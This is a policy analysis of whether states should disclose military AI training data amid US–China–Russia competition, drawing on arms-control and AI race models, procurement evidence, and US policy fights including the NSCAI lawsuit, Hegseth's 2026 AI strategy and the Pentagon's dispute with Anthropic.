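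The other condition limits how much the watching state may learn. Inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also see how a base is laid out and what state the army is in. Once the watching state has learned enough, it would rather use that knowledge to attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. Suppose this happens once inspections are thorough enough to detect 50% of cheating. Then the two states can agree to limit the weapon worth 30, with inspections that detect between 37.5% and 50%. They can't agree to limit the weapon worth 40, because catching cheating would require more openness than the inspected state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off.

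In one model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the states could make the inspections thorough enough. In that model, distrust alone can't explain why arms control fails.

The trade-off is more severe when what inspectors must look for is kept near other secrets. A ban on making uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons needs inspections at a few large plants, but a ban on turning that material into weapons might need them at many military bases, where other secrets are close by. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow its government. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. So a state may refuse inspections even when it has nothing forbidden to hide, and an armed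 force's refusal to show its data is weak evidence that the data is bad.

Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in three settings that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The 40% figure is not an estimate of how much arming the trade-off caused, and the same settings include successful agreements.

The trade-off looks severe for military AI. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one, so outsiders would have to examine its software, which might expose weaknesses. A government could also change the software as soon as the inspectors had left. Training data makes the trade-off worse. Suppose the air force and its neighbour agreed never to fly a recogniser in conditions missing from its training data. To check compliance, the neighbour's inspectors would need to see the share of images taken in each condition, including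 the 2% taken in snow. The neighbour could use the same figures to decide where to hide its tanks.

Coe and Vaynman's model favours limits that a rival can observe from outside. For example, if a country agrees to keep its armed drones 20 kilometres from the border, its neighbour can check by radar. The model favours disclosing data only if there is a way to show whether a rule has been kept without revealing much else.

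### When a state gains by showing what it can do

A state may disclose information in return for an agreement or a safer race, but it can also do so to gain an advantage over a rival. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, studied capabilities that depend on the enemy not knowing about them. A tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a method of disabling an enemy's missiles may stop working once the enemy understands it and repairs the flaw. However, a capability nobody knows about can't deter anyone, as Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device to destroy the world but keeps it secret.

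Long explained their answer in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an *International Security* podcast interview. A government should consider whether it has other ways of doing the same job and how quickly the rival could fix the weakness the capability exploits. If it has other ways and the rival would be slow to respond, it can reveal the capability. If the capability is unique and the weakness is easy to fix, the government should keep it secret. The mixed cases need judgement.

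Their main example is American tracking of Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States kept this ability secret because it had few other sources of warning and thought the Soviet Union could easily respond. A spy ring exposed it, and the Soviet Union built longer-range missiles so that its submarines could stay nearer home. By the 1980s the United States had recovered much of the ability and believed that Soviet industry would struggle to build quieter submarines. American admirals then discussed the tracking quite openly before Congress to persuade Soviet leaders that they couldn't catch up.

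Long thinks such revelations work best in peacetime, because during a crisis a rival may back down, repair the weaknesses it has just learned about and return two years later. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* is more favorable to revelations during a crisis and describes three uses for them: replacing direct military action, making a confrontation less risky and making up for weakness on the battlefield.

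A state can sometimes show what a capability does while hiding how it works. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviet Union know that American stealth aircraft were effective while feeding it misleading details about the technology. They found no sign that the Soviet Union had built a countermeasure by 1988.

A recogniser's effect is what it can find, and its mechanism is partly its training data. If the air force's drones could find camouflaged tanks in several ways, and the neighbour would need years to replace its camouflage, the air force might gain by demonstrating this ability, but it would have no reason to publish the training images. If the recogniser relied on one quirk of the tanks' paint, the air force would be wise to say nothing.

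This argument gives a state a reason to advertise its strengths, but campaigners want to know about its faults. An air force that followed Green and Long's advice would never choose to reveal that it had few images of snow in its training data, except perhaps after it had collected more. Nor would it publish a labelling rule that counted civil defence workers as fighters. It could disclose information voluntarily and still keep secret everything that leads to wrongful strikes.

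### Showing capability and showing care

In most of these models, rivals learn about capability, meaning how strong a system is. States could also reveal how careful they are, meaning whether they test their systems, keep records, check labels and restrict use to conditions they have tested. Disclosing training data reveals both. If an air force's datasheet lists many kinds of snow image, this suggests that the air force was thorough and that its recogniser will be hard to fool in winter.

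In the race model, revealing precautions can make both sides better off. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader ends up with a safety level of 0.6 and a payoff of 0.6, and its rival gets 0.3. If both instead kept a safety level of 0.8, the leader would still win, the payoffs would rise to 0.8 and 0.4, and the risk of disaster would halve from 40% to 20%. But the rival could then win by secretly dropping to just below 0.5, for a payoff of almost 0.5. The higher level lasts only if each side can see the other's precautions and respond when they slip. Without such an arrangement, a leader that revealed its caution would only show its rival how much room there was to overtake.

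The chance of exposure can also change behaviour without an agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers who skip precautions move faster, but with some probability other people find out and refuse to adopt their product. Suppose a careless developer would win 6 of a market worth 10 against a careful rival, while two careful developers would win 5 each and pay 1 for their precautions. Carelessness stops being more profitable once the chance of exposure reaches one in three. Military software has no ordinary market, so the penalty would have to come from legislators who cut off funding or allies who refuse to use the system. They would need to see evidence of care, but would not need to share it with a rival.

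*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, by philosophers and lawyers, accepts that states may develop such weapons but argues that they should avoid frightening other states into deploying theirs untested. It suggests that states publish how they test and review AI weapons without revealing technical details. They might also share an individual weapon's general characteristics without its full training data. The paper describes a public commitment to review as a "costly signal" to other states. But a promise alone is easy to make, and a rival has no particular reason to believe it. Test results would be more convincing, but detailed results would reveal information about capability, so the transparency–security trade-off would still apply.

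The paper acknowledges that sharing safety methods also carries a risk, because an adversary could use them to field more reliable weapons, which would be more dangerous to the state that shared the methods. But an unreliable enemy weapon may kill civilians or start an unintended fight. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain that might make sharing worthwhile, in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the rival agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

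The table sets out what each model supports when applied to a recogniser.

| Model | Disclosure it supports | Disclosure it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure games | Small steps that the other side matches, such as one datasheet each a year | A whole dataset, released alone |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capabilities, when enmity is low and cutting corners matters a great deal | Capabilities, between close and hostile rivals |
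| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Overall performance, when a small lead decides little | Overall performance, when a small lead decides the race |
| Coe and Vaynman | The least that will show whether a state has kept an agreement | Statistics or images that show where a system fails |
| Green and Long | Demonstrations of strengths that a rival can't soon counter | The data behind them |

None of these models supports publishing a complete military dataset, but they describe only what rivals learn, so they are compatible with showing the dataset to the military's own lawyers and testers.

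### Where the assumptions fail

The two race models assume that disclosing a capability does not reduce it. That holds when a neighbour learns only the recogniser's score, but a neighbour that obtains the training images can use them to fool the recogniser, so releasing them reduces the capability. The finding that open knowledge can make races safer therefore applies to scores and demonstrations, and can't justify releasing a dataset.

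Both models also assume that a disaster harms every competitor equally. That fits an example Emery-Xu and colleagues mention, Edward Teller's fear that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. But when a recogniser mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher, the people killed usually live in the other country. A government that gives their deaths little weight would take few precautions even with an enormous lead and no pressure from a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues do test what happens when states value disasters differently, and find that the race becomes more dangerous as states care less about disasters. Disclosure therefore has a role that the race models omit, because a government has more to lose from carelessness if voters and legislators learn about wrongful deaths and punish it for them.

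In these models, precautions slow a team down, as some military precautions do. The air force might have to wait a winter to collect enough snow images, and having a person check every alert takes time. But some precautions also make the system better at its job. More snow images would help the recogniser find tanks as well as avoid mistaking lorries for them. In such cases, a competitive air force has its own reason to fix its data, if it knows about the fault.

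The models assume that each team can set its safety level exactly. But an air force whose recogniser scored 98% on a test without snow believes its safety level is high when it is low. In the race model, teams that know nothing about capabilities, even their own, are the safest, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them win. This doesn't mean armed forces should know less about their own systems. Not knowing who is ahead may make them more cautious, but they can't fix a recogniser's faults if they don't know about them.

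The race models also assume that information is accurate, and they don't explain where it comes from. Real governments choose what to reveal, and they exaggerate, as Soviet leaders did about their missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy. If so, the amount of information states have both affects the race and depends on it. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they take the information conditions as given, and suggest that future models let states choose whether to disclose or spy.

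Most of the models have two players and treat each as a single decision-maker. But a datasheet published for one rival reaches all of them, and having more rivals can increase the danger. With open knowledge, enmity 1 and a maximum capability of 1, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a 67% risk of disaster for two teams and 83% for five. Governments are also divided internally. Green and Long describe classified American war games in which many players have no clearance for the secret systems they are supposed to use. One wargamer called such systems "magic pixie dust" because the players must trust that they exist and will work. A government in that position can't weigh the advantages and disadvantages of disclosure as a player in these models does, since few of its officials know enough to estimate the payoffs.

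Finally, Armstrong and colleagues model a race that ends when the first team to succeed wins a prize large enough to change the world. An air force that retrains its recogniser every month is in a contest with no such end, in which it repeatedly gains and loses small leads. The more a contest resembles this, the lower its decisiveness and the safer it is for rivals to know how they compare. The models do not establish whether the competition between the United States, China and Russia is in fact more like this or more like a race for a single prize.

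## How far the United States, China and Russia are in a race

Officials who say that the United States can't disclose military data because it is in a race are usually making four separate claims. Some could be true while others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Why it matters for disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The rivals are building up in response to each other | One side's purchases change after the other's | Information can speed up or slow down such a spiral |
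| The rival is level or ahead | Comparable measures of forces in service | Giving away a small lead costs more |
| The rival would disclose nothing in return | What it has published, and how it answers offers | One-sided disclosure is the most expensive kind |
| Disclosure would change the balance | Something the rival lacks and the data would supply | If the rival gains nothing, the objection fails |

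### Whether each side is responding to the other

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, objects to calling the competition an arms race. His paper *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. Under that definition, two or more countries of roughly comparable strength are in an arms race when their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of pressure from each other rather than politics at home. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in a race at more than 10%, sometimes 20% to 25%. A budget growing 4.5% a year doubles in about 16 years, while one growing 25% a year doubles in about three.

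Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about rivalry and strength, but he thought they did not meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for 2020, or 0.7% of a total above $700 billion. Private companies spend much more on AI, but mostly on things other than weapons.

This test works less well for software than for battleships. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in one year, the defence budget would have grown by only 0.7%, so two countries could compete intensely over military AI without coming near Wallace's threshold. Scharre's figures show that AI was not driving up defence budgets in 2020, but not whether the two sides were copying and countering each other's software.

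In April 2026 the New York Times reporters Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, in *US, China race to build AI weapons*, put the Pentagon's latest request for autonomous systems at more than $13 billion. Compared with $5 billion in 2020, that would mean growth of about 17% a year before adjusting for inflation. But the 2020 figure covers AI research, so the difference in categories could account for much of the rise.

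Total military spending is better evidence of a race. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put US military spending in 2025 at $954 billion and China's at $336 billion, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. President Trump has since pressed Congress to approve $1.5 trillion, citing China as the reason. That would be 57% more than in 2025, or growth of about 25% a year if the increase took two years. If Congress agrees, US spending will be growing at the pace of an arms race.

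China's published budget grew more slowly, by roughly 7% in 2026, according to an article by two Hudson Institute scholars that Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, summarised. That is above Wallace's normal rate and below his threshold, though the published budget may leave out some military spending. The Long Term Strategy Group, an American defence consultancy, estimated that China bought $158 billion of military equipment in 2024, $6 billion more than the Pentagon, and had been ahead since 2022. It also found that American spending slowed while Chinese spending accelerated, but in a spiral both should have accelerated.

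Individual decisions give clearer signs of a response. In September 2025 Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un watched a parade in Beijing that included drones able to fly into battle beside fighter jets. Three US defence and intelligence officials told Frenkel and colleagues that the Pentagon concluded its own programme for such drones was lagging. Officials pushed American companies to move faster, and in March 2026 Anduril began making similar drones in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. A defence official said this was partly an effort to close the gap with China. But production was already scheduled, so the parade probably sped up a programme that would have gone ahead anyway.

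The best evidence of China's response comes from its army's purchasing documents. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a Georgetown University study, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers translated the requests with a language model, then read a large subset themselves and checked translations against the Chinese. Many were aimed at American strengths, including requests for software to recognise submarines from sonar, combine sensor data to track ships, and work out a satellite's orbit. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises a Foreign Affairs article in which the same researchers described a cycle where each country's new technology pushes the other to develop more.

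Not every purchase fits that cycle. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision-support systems partly because it doubts its own officers' judgement, a problem it would have even without an American programme. The Hudson scholars argue that China is modernising its military mainly to make the country more resilient, for example against sanctions, and to deter others from intervening. Frenkel and colleagues note that France, Germany, Britain and Poland are rearming because they doubt America's commitment to NATO. Russia and Ukraine are the clearest case of rivals responding to each other, since each needs an advantage in the war they are fighting.

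Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, but he doesn't think it is safe. For example, Germany used poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. Both armies ended up with a weapon that made soldiers suffer more and gave neither side much advantage. Scharre wants governments to stop claiming that there is a race, because forces afraid of falling behind may skip tests.

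His own example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, and no rival was involved. Ending talk of a race would remove only one reason armed forces field equipment too early.

### Who is ahead

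Frenkel and colleagues found no clear leader. Many programmes are still in development and governments classify their budgets, so intelligence agencies look for clues in rival countries' factories, parades and weapons deals. In August 2026 the Pentagon official Emil Michael warned that China could overtake the United States in technology and endanger American military superiority, according to RIA Novosti's *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026). His warning implies that China was still behind. Which country leads also depends on what is being compared.

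| Measure | Apparent leader | According to | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced AI models | United States | Probasco and colleagues | Armed forces may use weaker models better |
| Drones that fly with fighter jets | China | Officials quoted by Frenkel and colleagues | A parade can't show whether the software works |
| Total military spending, 2025 | United States | Stockholm institute | The same money buys more in China |
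| Equipment bought, 2024 | China | Long Term Strategy Group | The result depends on how analysts price Chinese weapons |

In an October 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre described the contest more fully, as an "adoption competition". He argued that the United States and China will have access to roughly the same AI, because ideas about algorithms spread quickly and the leading American laboratories are perhaps six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He estimated that the US military is at least five years, and perhaps ten, behind those laboratories in using what they produce. With a delay that long, a one-year lead in the laboratory counts for very little. The advantage goes to the force that works out how to use the technology and reorganises itself to do so, and Scharre saw no clear leader in doing this. He also repeated that AI took only about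 1% of the US defence budget, but that figure came from work by Bloomberg some years earlier and is not evidence about spending in 2025.

Part of this account is already out of date. By March 2026 the Pentagon had approved two companies' current language models for classified systems, so its delay for these models was much shorter than five years. A five-year delay remains plausible for recognisers and drones, which have to go through years of weapons purchasing. The Pentagon can also lose access to models it has approved. The Decoder reports that the US government has since classified Anthropic, one of the two companies, as a supply chain risk, which the Georgetown researchers found worrying.

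In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI and found that most of the writers believed the United States was ahead. Officers or researchers affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the articles, and engineers in the defence industry wrote another 16. A group at Tsinghua University described Chinese military AI as still in its infancy. Bresnick thinks that exaggerates the weakness. But criticising the PLA can damage a career in China, so these admissions deserve more trust than similar complaints from American officials who want larger budgets.

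Both sides may be right, since the Chinese articles are several years old and covered the whole field, while the American alarm of 2025 was about drones. Neither has much evidence. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a chapter from an American research institute, concludes that outsiders can't accurately measure how far Chinese forces have put AI into use, because they lack reliable information. Probasco and colleagues don't know whether any of the requests they read led to a working system.

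### The missile gap

American estimates of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s show how a government can overestimate a rival's strength when it has to guess. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of missiles, and American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so analysts couldn't rule out launch sites elsewhere. They instead estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build, and the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest numbers. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. From August 1960, American satellites photographed far more Soviet territory, and in September 1961 US intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

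Trump told Congress that China spends more than $4 trillion on its military, including subsidies, which is about twelve times the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's figure. Hindustan Times' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* reports that Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, which argues for restraint in American foreign policy, has called "threat inflation" a major problem in judging Chinese forces. The head of the Long Term Strategy Group rejects the criticism, saying that her study estimated what comparable equipment would cost the United States to buy. That is a reasonable way to compare the size of two arsenals, but it overstates what China paid if Chinese factories are cheaper.

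The comparison fails in one important way, because most of the Soviet missiles in the American estimate didn't exist, while much of the Chinese build-up is visible. By the consultancy's count, China has the world's largest navy by number of ships and the largest stock of surface-to-surface missiles.

AI is also harder to assess than missiles. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that a government can count a rival's aircraft and tanks, but has no good way, short of fighting, to tell whose software controls drone swarms better. Satellites settled the argument over missiles within about a year. No comparable tool can observe the accuracy of a rival's recognition software from a distance, so an estimate of Chinese AI that is too high or too low could go uncorrected for much longer.

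The missile gap, which campaigners for openness sometimes cite as an argument for disclosure, mostly supports disclosure by the side whose strength others are guessing at. Publishing datasheets would teach the Pentagon nothing about China, but it might correct Chinese overestimates of American AI. Those overestimates also matter if PLA buyers are trying to match capabilities that the United States doesn't have. Better information about Soviet missiles in 1961 also came too late to stop the American build-up.

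### What China and Russia say and what they disclose

In March 2026 Jiang Bin, the spokesman for China's defence ministry, said that "all relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, according to TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster. He warned against algorithms with "the power to determine life and death" and promised to work with other countries on rules for AI, with the United Nations at the centre. He was responding to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so the statement was also an attack on a rival. He did not offer to show anyone how China controls its own weapons.

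China had been more specific in a 2022 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons. It proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features. Two of these are that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it keeps learning in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so China could accept the ban and still build most of what its engineers are working on. Russia has said at the same talks that people should keep control over autonomous weapons but that each state should decide what form the control takes, so an outsider would have trouble showing that Russia had broken its word.

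Reports about actual weapons are hard to reconcile with these positions. Two US officials told Frenkel and colleagues that China and Russia are experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions alone. They said that China is developing groups of dozens of drones that coordinate attacks without human input, and that Russia is building Lancet drones that circle in the air and pick their own targets. The officials are anonymous and work for a rival of both countries, but the Chinese requests partly support their claims. According to The Decoder, the requests include swarms that would identify, track and attack targets together. Most of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues read, however, were for finding and following targets, which would still allow a person to decide whether to fire.

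The contradiction is clearer in space. China says it opposes putting weapons there, yet the PLA asked for software to detect satellites, determine which way they are facing and track them more precisely. Probasco and colleagues add that the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object a sensor detects, so some of these requests may be for surveillance.

The requests are surprisingly detailed and describe projects in fields that the PLA usually keeps secret, including offensive cyber operations and fake video. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA published them to attract companies outside the traditional defence industry, which would not otherwise have known about the work. The PLA evidently decided that reaching those companies was worth letting the Americans read the requests too. The documents are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual requests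 because of their sensitivity, so other researchers can't easily check their interpretation.

This is weak support for the hope that China would match an American disclosure. The PLA opened up for its own reasons, and it published a list of what it wanted, without any test results or training data. It has also never issued official guidance on "intelligentized" warfare (war fought with AI), and Bresnick finds that its definitions of the term are deliberately vague.

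Exchanges about testing are more promising, because Chinese specialists also worry about reliability. Writers in Bresnick's sample complained that the PLA's standards and testing were too weak, and feared that unreliable AI could kill civilians, hit their own side or start a war. Scharre found similar scepticism among the Chinese officers he has met. Probasco and colleagues doubt that the two governments will sign anything binding, but think that continued talks could produce minimum technical standards for decision-support systems. Nobody knows whether China would respond to a datasheet with one of its own, because no government has offered it one.

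American secrecy also matters to any judgement about reciprocity. Scharre says the Pentagon has no good internal figure for its AI spending. A Chinese official could fairly ask why China should disclose first.

### What the data would add to Chinese and Russian forces

Published American data would help China most where its own data is poor, and Chinese writers describe many such weaknesses. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy said that the PLA still kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it, so other units couldn't train systems on it. Others said that the PLA kept poor track of what data it had. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, points out that China's last major war was with Vietnam in 1979. Its armed forces have turned to war games and computer models as a substitute for combat experience. Several writers in Bresnick's sample distrusted that substitute because exercises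 lack the scale and intensity of combat, and a system that learned from them may behave differently in a real battle. Even footage of real fighting is hard to label, because the enemy is trying to deceive whoever watches it.

These articles predate the purchases of 2023 and 2024, and the PLA has been trying to fill the gaps. It asked for data on ocean noise, temperature and salinity, which affect how sonar finds submarines, and for the storage and computing power to handle that data. Chinese researchers have also proposed methods that need fewer labelled examples, such as reusing what a model learned from a similar task. If those methods work well, foreign datasets will be less useful to them. But the Georgetown researchers wrote in 2026 that the PLA still lacked many of the datasets it needed, including secret imagery of military equipment and the electromagnetic signatures of radars and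 weapons.

That supports keeping such collections secret, especially any entries on American equipment. An army that struggles to label its own data would also gain more than most from a ready-to-use foreign dataset. Scharre's emphasis on adoption is only a partial answer. An organisation that can't circulate its own records may be slow to use foreign ones, but a single laboratory with a good dataset could train a recognition model without waiting for the rest of the PLA to reform.

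Russia has been fighting in Ukraine since 2022 and uses the war to test and refine its drones, according to analysts cited by Frenkel and colleagues. Scharre notes that most drones there are still remotely controlled. Pilots who steer by camera need live video, so ordinary flights can produce footage that engineers could later label. Much less is public about how Russia stores or labels this footage than about Chinese practice, and the footage may not make a usable dataset. Still, Russia can collect new examples of modern combat every day, and probably needs American ones less than China does. China seems to want to learn from the war second-hand, as the PLA has requested software that quickly translates Ukrainian texts, documents and images.

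The Chinese requests roughly show how much a rival can learn from general descriptions. From thousands of descriptions of what the PLA wanted, Probasco and colleagues worked out its priorities and recommended that the United States invest in deception and in ways of hiding from Chinese sensors. They couldn't tell how well any system worked or how to fool a particular one. American intelligence agencies may have learned more by combining the same documents with secret sources. A Chinese analyst with a one-paragraph summary of each American system would be in much the same position as Probasco's team, and would know roughly what the Pentagon was building without being able to copy it.

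## How the race argument has been used against and for regulation

In December 2015, when the Pentagon still had little military AI, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work already wanted rivals kept guessing about it. He was promoting the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to restore the American military advantage with newer technology, much of it related to AI, as Russia and China developed their own stealth fighters, cyber weapons and precision missiles. *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017), an article for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, quotes him as wanting "our competitors to wonder what's behind the black curtain".

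Without opposing any particular rule, Work was hinting that the United States had something worth fearing while refusing to say what. Such a hint may deter a rival, but it may also lead the rival to arm against the worst it can imagine, as the United States did during the missile gap. Work expected the advantage to be brief, according to Breaking Defense's *Will US Pursue Enhanced Human Ops* (2015). If he was right, secrecy could only have delayed rivals.

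Some accounts have probably overstated how much of the plan's money was for AI. Conn describes the $12 billion to $15 billion that the Pentagon sought for 2017 as money for AI and autonomous weapons. i360Gov's *The Pentagon wants at least $12 billion to fund AI weapon technology* has a similar headline, but its text says the money was for war games, experiments and demonstrations of new technologies in general. Bloomberg Government could find only about $5 billion of AI research in the 2020 defence budget, so AI was probably only part of the earlier request.

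### A commission that met in private

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to recommend policy to lawmakers and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In their final report in spring 2021, the commissioners wrote that without action the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade. *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, a critical article in the online foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft, quotes their warning that delay would "push all of the risk onto the next generation of Americans".

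The commissioners were right to count delay itself as a danger. An army that keeps bad software for five years while it tests a replacement may lose soldiers as a result. But the phrase "all of the risk" goes too far, because early use puts some of the risk on people alive now, including civilians near the targets. The commissioners also asked for safeguards on the government's use of AI, so they didn't treat the race as a reason to drop every rule.

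In its first year, the commission closed all its plenary and working-group meetings to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, sued in 2019 to open the commission's meetings and records. The case depended on two American laws. The Freedom of Information Act requires an agency to hand over existing documents when somebody asks for them. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires certain advisory bodies to announce their meetings, hold them in public and publish their records without waiting for a request.

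The court ruled in December 2019 that the first law applied to the commission. In June 2020, the US District Court for the District of Columbia held in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020) that one body could be subject to both laws and that the commission was, Lawfare reported. By July 2021, when EPIC (2021) announced a settlement, the commission had held public meetings and released thousands of pages.

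Openness did not stop the commission from finishing its report. This is only weak evidence about training data, because the pages gave policy advice, which is much less useful to an enemy than a list of the conditions in which a recogniser fails. The difference between the two laws matters more. A legislator who has never heard of the air force's vehicle recogniser can't request its datasheet, so a right to ask is of little use without a duty to publish at least a list of systems.

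### Companies that cite China

Technology companies have used a version of the race argument against civilian regulation, saying that it would bind American firms but not Chinese ones and so help China. Responsible Statecraft reported, before Donald Trump returned to office, that Meta had spent more than $85 million on a campaign through a group called the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements describing AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, said that his party would not support significant AI regulation, in order to preserve American dominance.

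The article is an opinion piece by an opponent of the industry, but some of its evidence comes from the industry's side. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that when he mentions China to officials in Washington who favour regulation, they change their minds and start talking about the need for American companies to win. He has an interest in making the argument sound effective, but he was describing his own tactic, and the lobbying succeeded, at least in Congress, which passed no broad AI law. Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, as he had promised.

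None of these fights was about military datasets, but they matter to the armed forces because militaries adapt commercial models and can't obtain records that the makers never kept. A law requiring every developer to document its training data would create records that the Pentagon could request. Lobbyists who defeat such a law by citing competition with China also leave American officers knowing less about their own tools. If the records go only to customers and regulators, China learns nothing from them.

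### Speed as policy

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He also wrote, without estimating either risk, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how far an AI system does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth's claim is therefore narrower than "speed matters more than safety", but it is still sweeping, because imperfect alignment includes errors such as a recognition system labelling lorries as rocket launchers.

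He did give instructions that put the claim into practice:

- The Pentagon must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and officials must treat this as a main criterion when they buy.
- Officials must remove "blockers", among which Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification alongside contracting and hiring.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
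- Officials must weigh risks as if the country were at war.

The board's power is the most important of these for disclosure. The board can waive non-statutory requirements, so it might be able to waive parts of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which is the Pentagon's own policy. It couldn't waive a duty imposed by Congress in a statute. Anyone who wants auditors to see a datasheet before a system enters service therefore has good reason to want a statute that requires it.

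There is a reasonable case for much of the strategy. Military purchasing is slow, and the models that soldiers use can be years old. Hegseth wants units to try systems in the field, report problems within days and get updates before an enemy can adapt. Field reports work well for some faults, since a pilot notices at once when software crashes or misses a tank in plain view, but they often miss mistaken identity. If a drone destroys a lorry that the screen labelled a rocket launcher, the unit may record a success, because the people who know it was a lorry are dead or on the other side of the front. Hegseth ordered measures of speed, usage and effect on missions, but none specifically of wrong identifications.

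Hegseth's cuts to the testing office and the civilian-harm teams don't appear in the strategy, so the strategy isn't proof that he made them because of China. The cuts remove people who might have delayed a system. They also reduce disclosure without changing any disclosure rules, because a smaller testing office can examine fewer programmes for its annual reports.

Yet the strategy favours openness within the department. Hegseth wrote that the American data advantage is "meaningless if our developers and operators cannot exploit it". He ordered every part of the department to deliver catalogues of its data within 30 days. He also authorised the chief AI office to release any of it to cleared users with a valid purpose, and required anyone who refused that office's requests to justify the refusal within seven days. He regards the data from two decades of American operations as something no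 other military can copy, so he wants the department to share it internally and keep it from outsiders.

An auditor could use the same reasoning to argue that if refusing to share data with a developer requires a written justification within a week, refusing to share it with a tester should too. The strategy also requires contractors to document how their systems connect, so that another company can replace a part without the original supplier's help. Hegseth could have required records of the systems' training data for the same competitive reason, since a replacement supplier would want to know what they were trained on.

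### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth also wanted models free of company policies that limit lawful military uses. He gave officials 180 days, or until about 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. By late February the department had given it an ultimatum. The Decoder reported that the government later classified the company as a supply chain risk.

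The argument was that a supplier's private limits would restrict American forces while Chinese forces had no such limits. That overstates the handicap in this case, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, such as xAI. For the same reason, Anthropic's limits did not protect anyone from weapons built on another company's model. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the ultimatum on 27 February by asking lawmakers to write such limits into law, so that safety would not depend on a company's policy. A law would bind every American supplier, which would fully reopen the question of what China would do.

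Neither side was arguing about training data, so the government could have won the dispute on every point without gaining any right to see the data Claude was trained on.

### The argument that China would sign and cheat

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the most complete case against international rules. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, the American institute that published the article in July. Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies.

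The United States and China want different world orders, so each will use AI to get its way, and no agreement can remove that conflict. China still has two reasons to favor arms control. First, American courts and agencies enforce a treaty once the United States has joined it, whereas the Chinese Communist Party decides for itself whether its members comply, so if both countries sign, only the United States is bound. Dodge and Hochberg think China has treated trade agreements this way for years, gaining access to foreign markets while blocking enforcement at home. Second, China is behind in the most advanced models and the chips that run them. A rule that slows everyone down helps whoever is behind, especially if that country ignores the rule.

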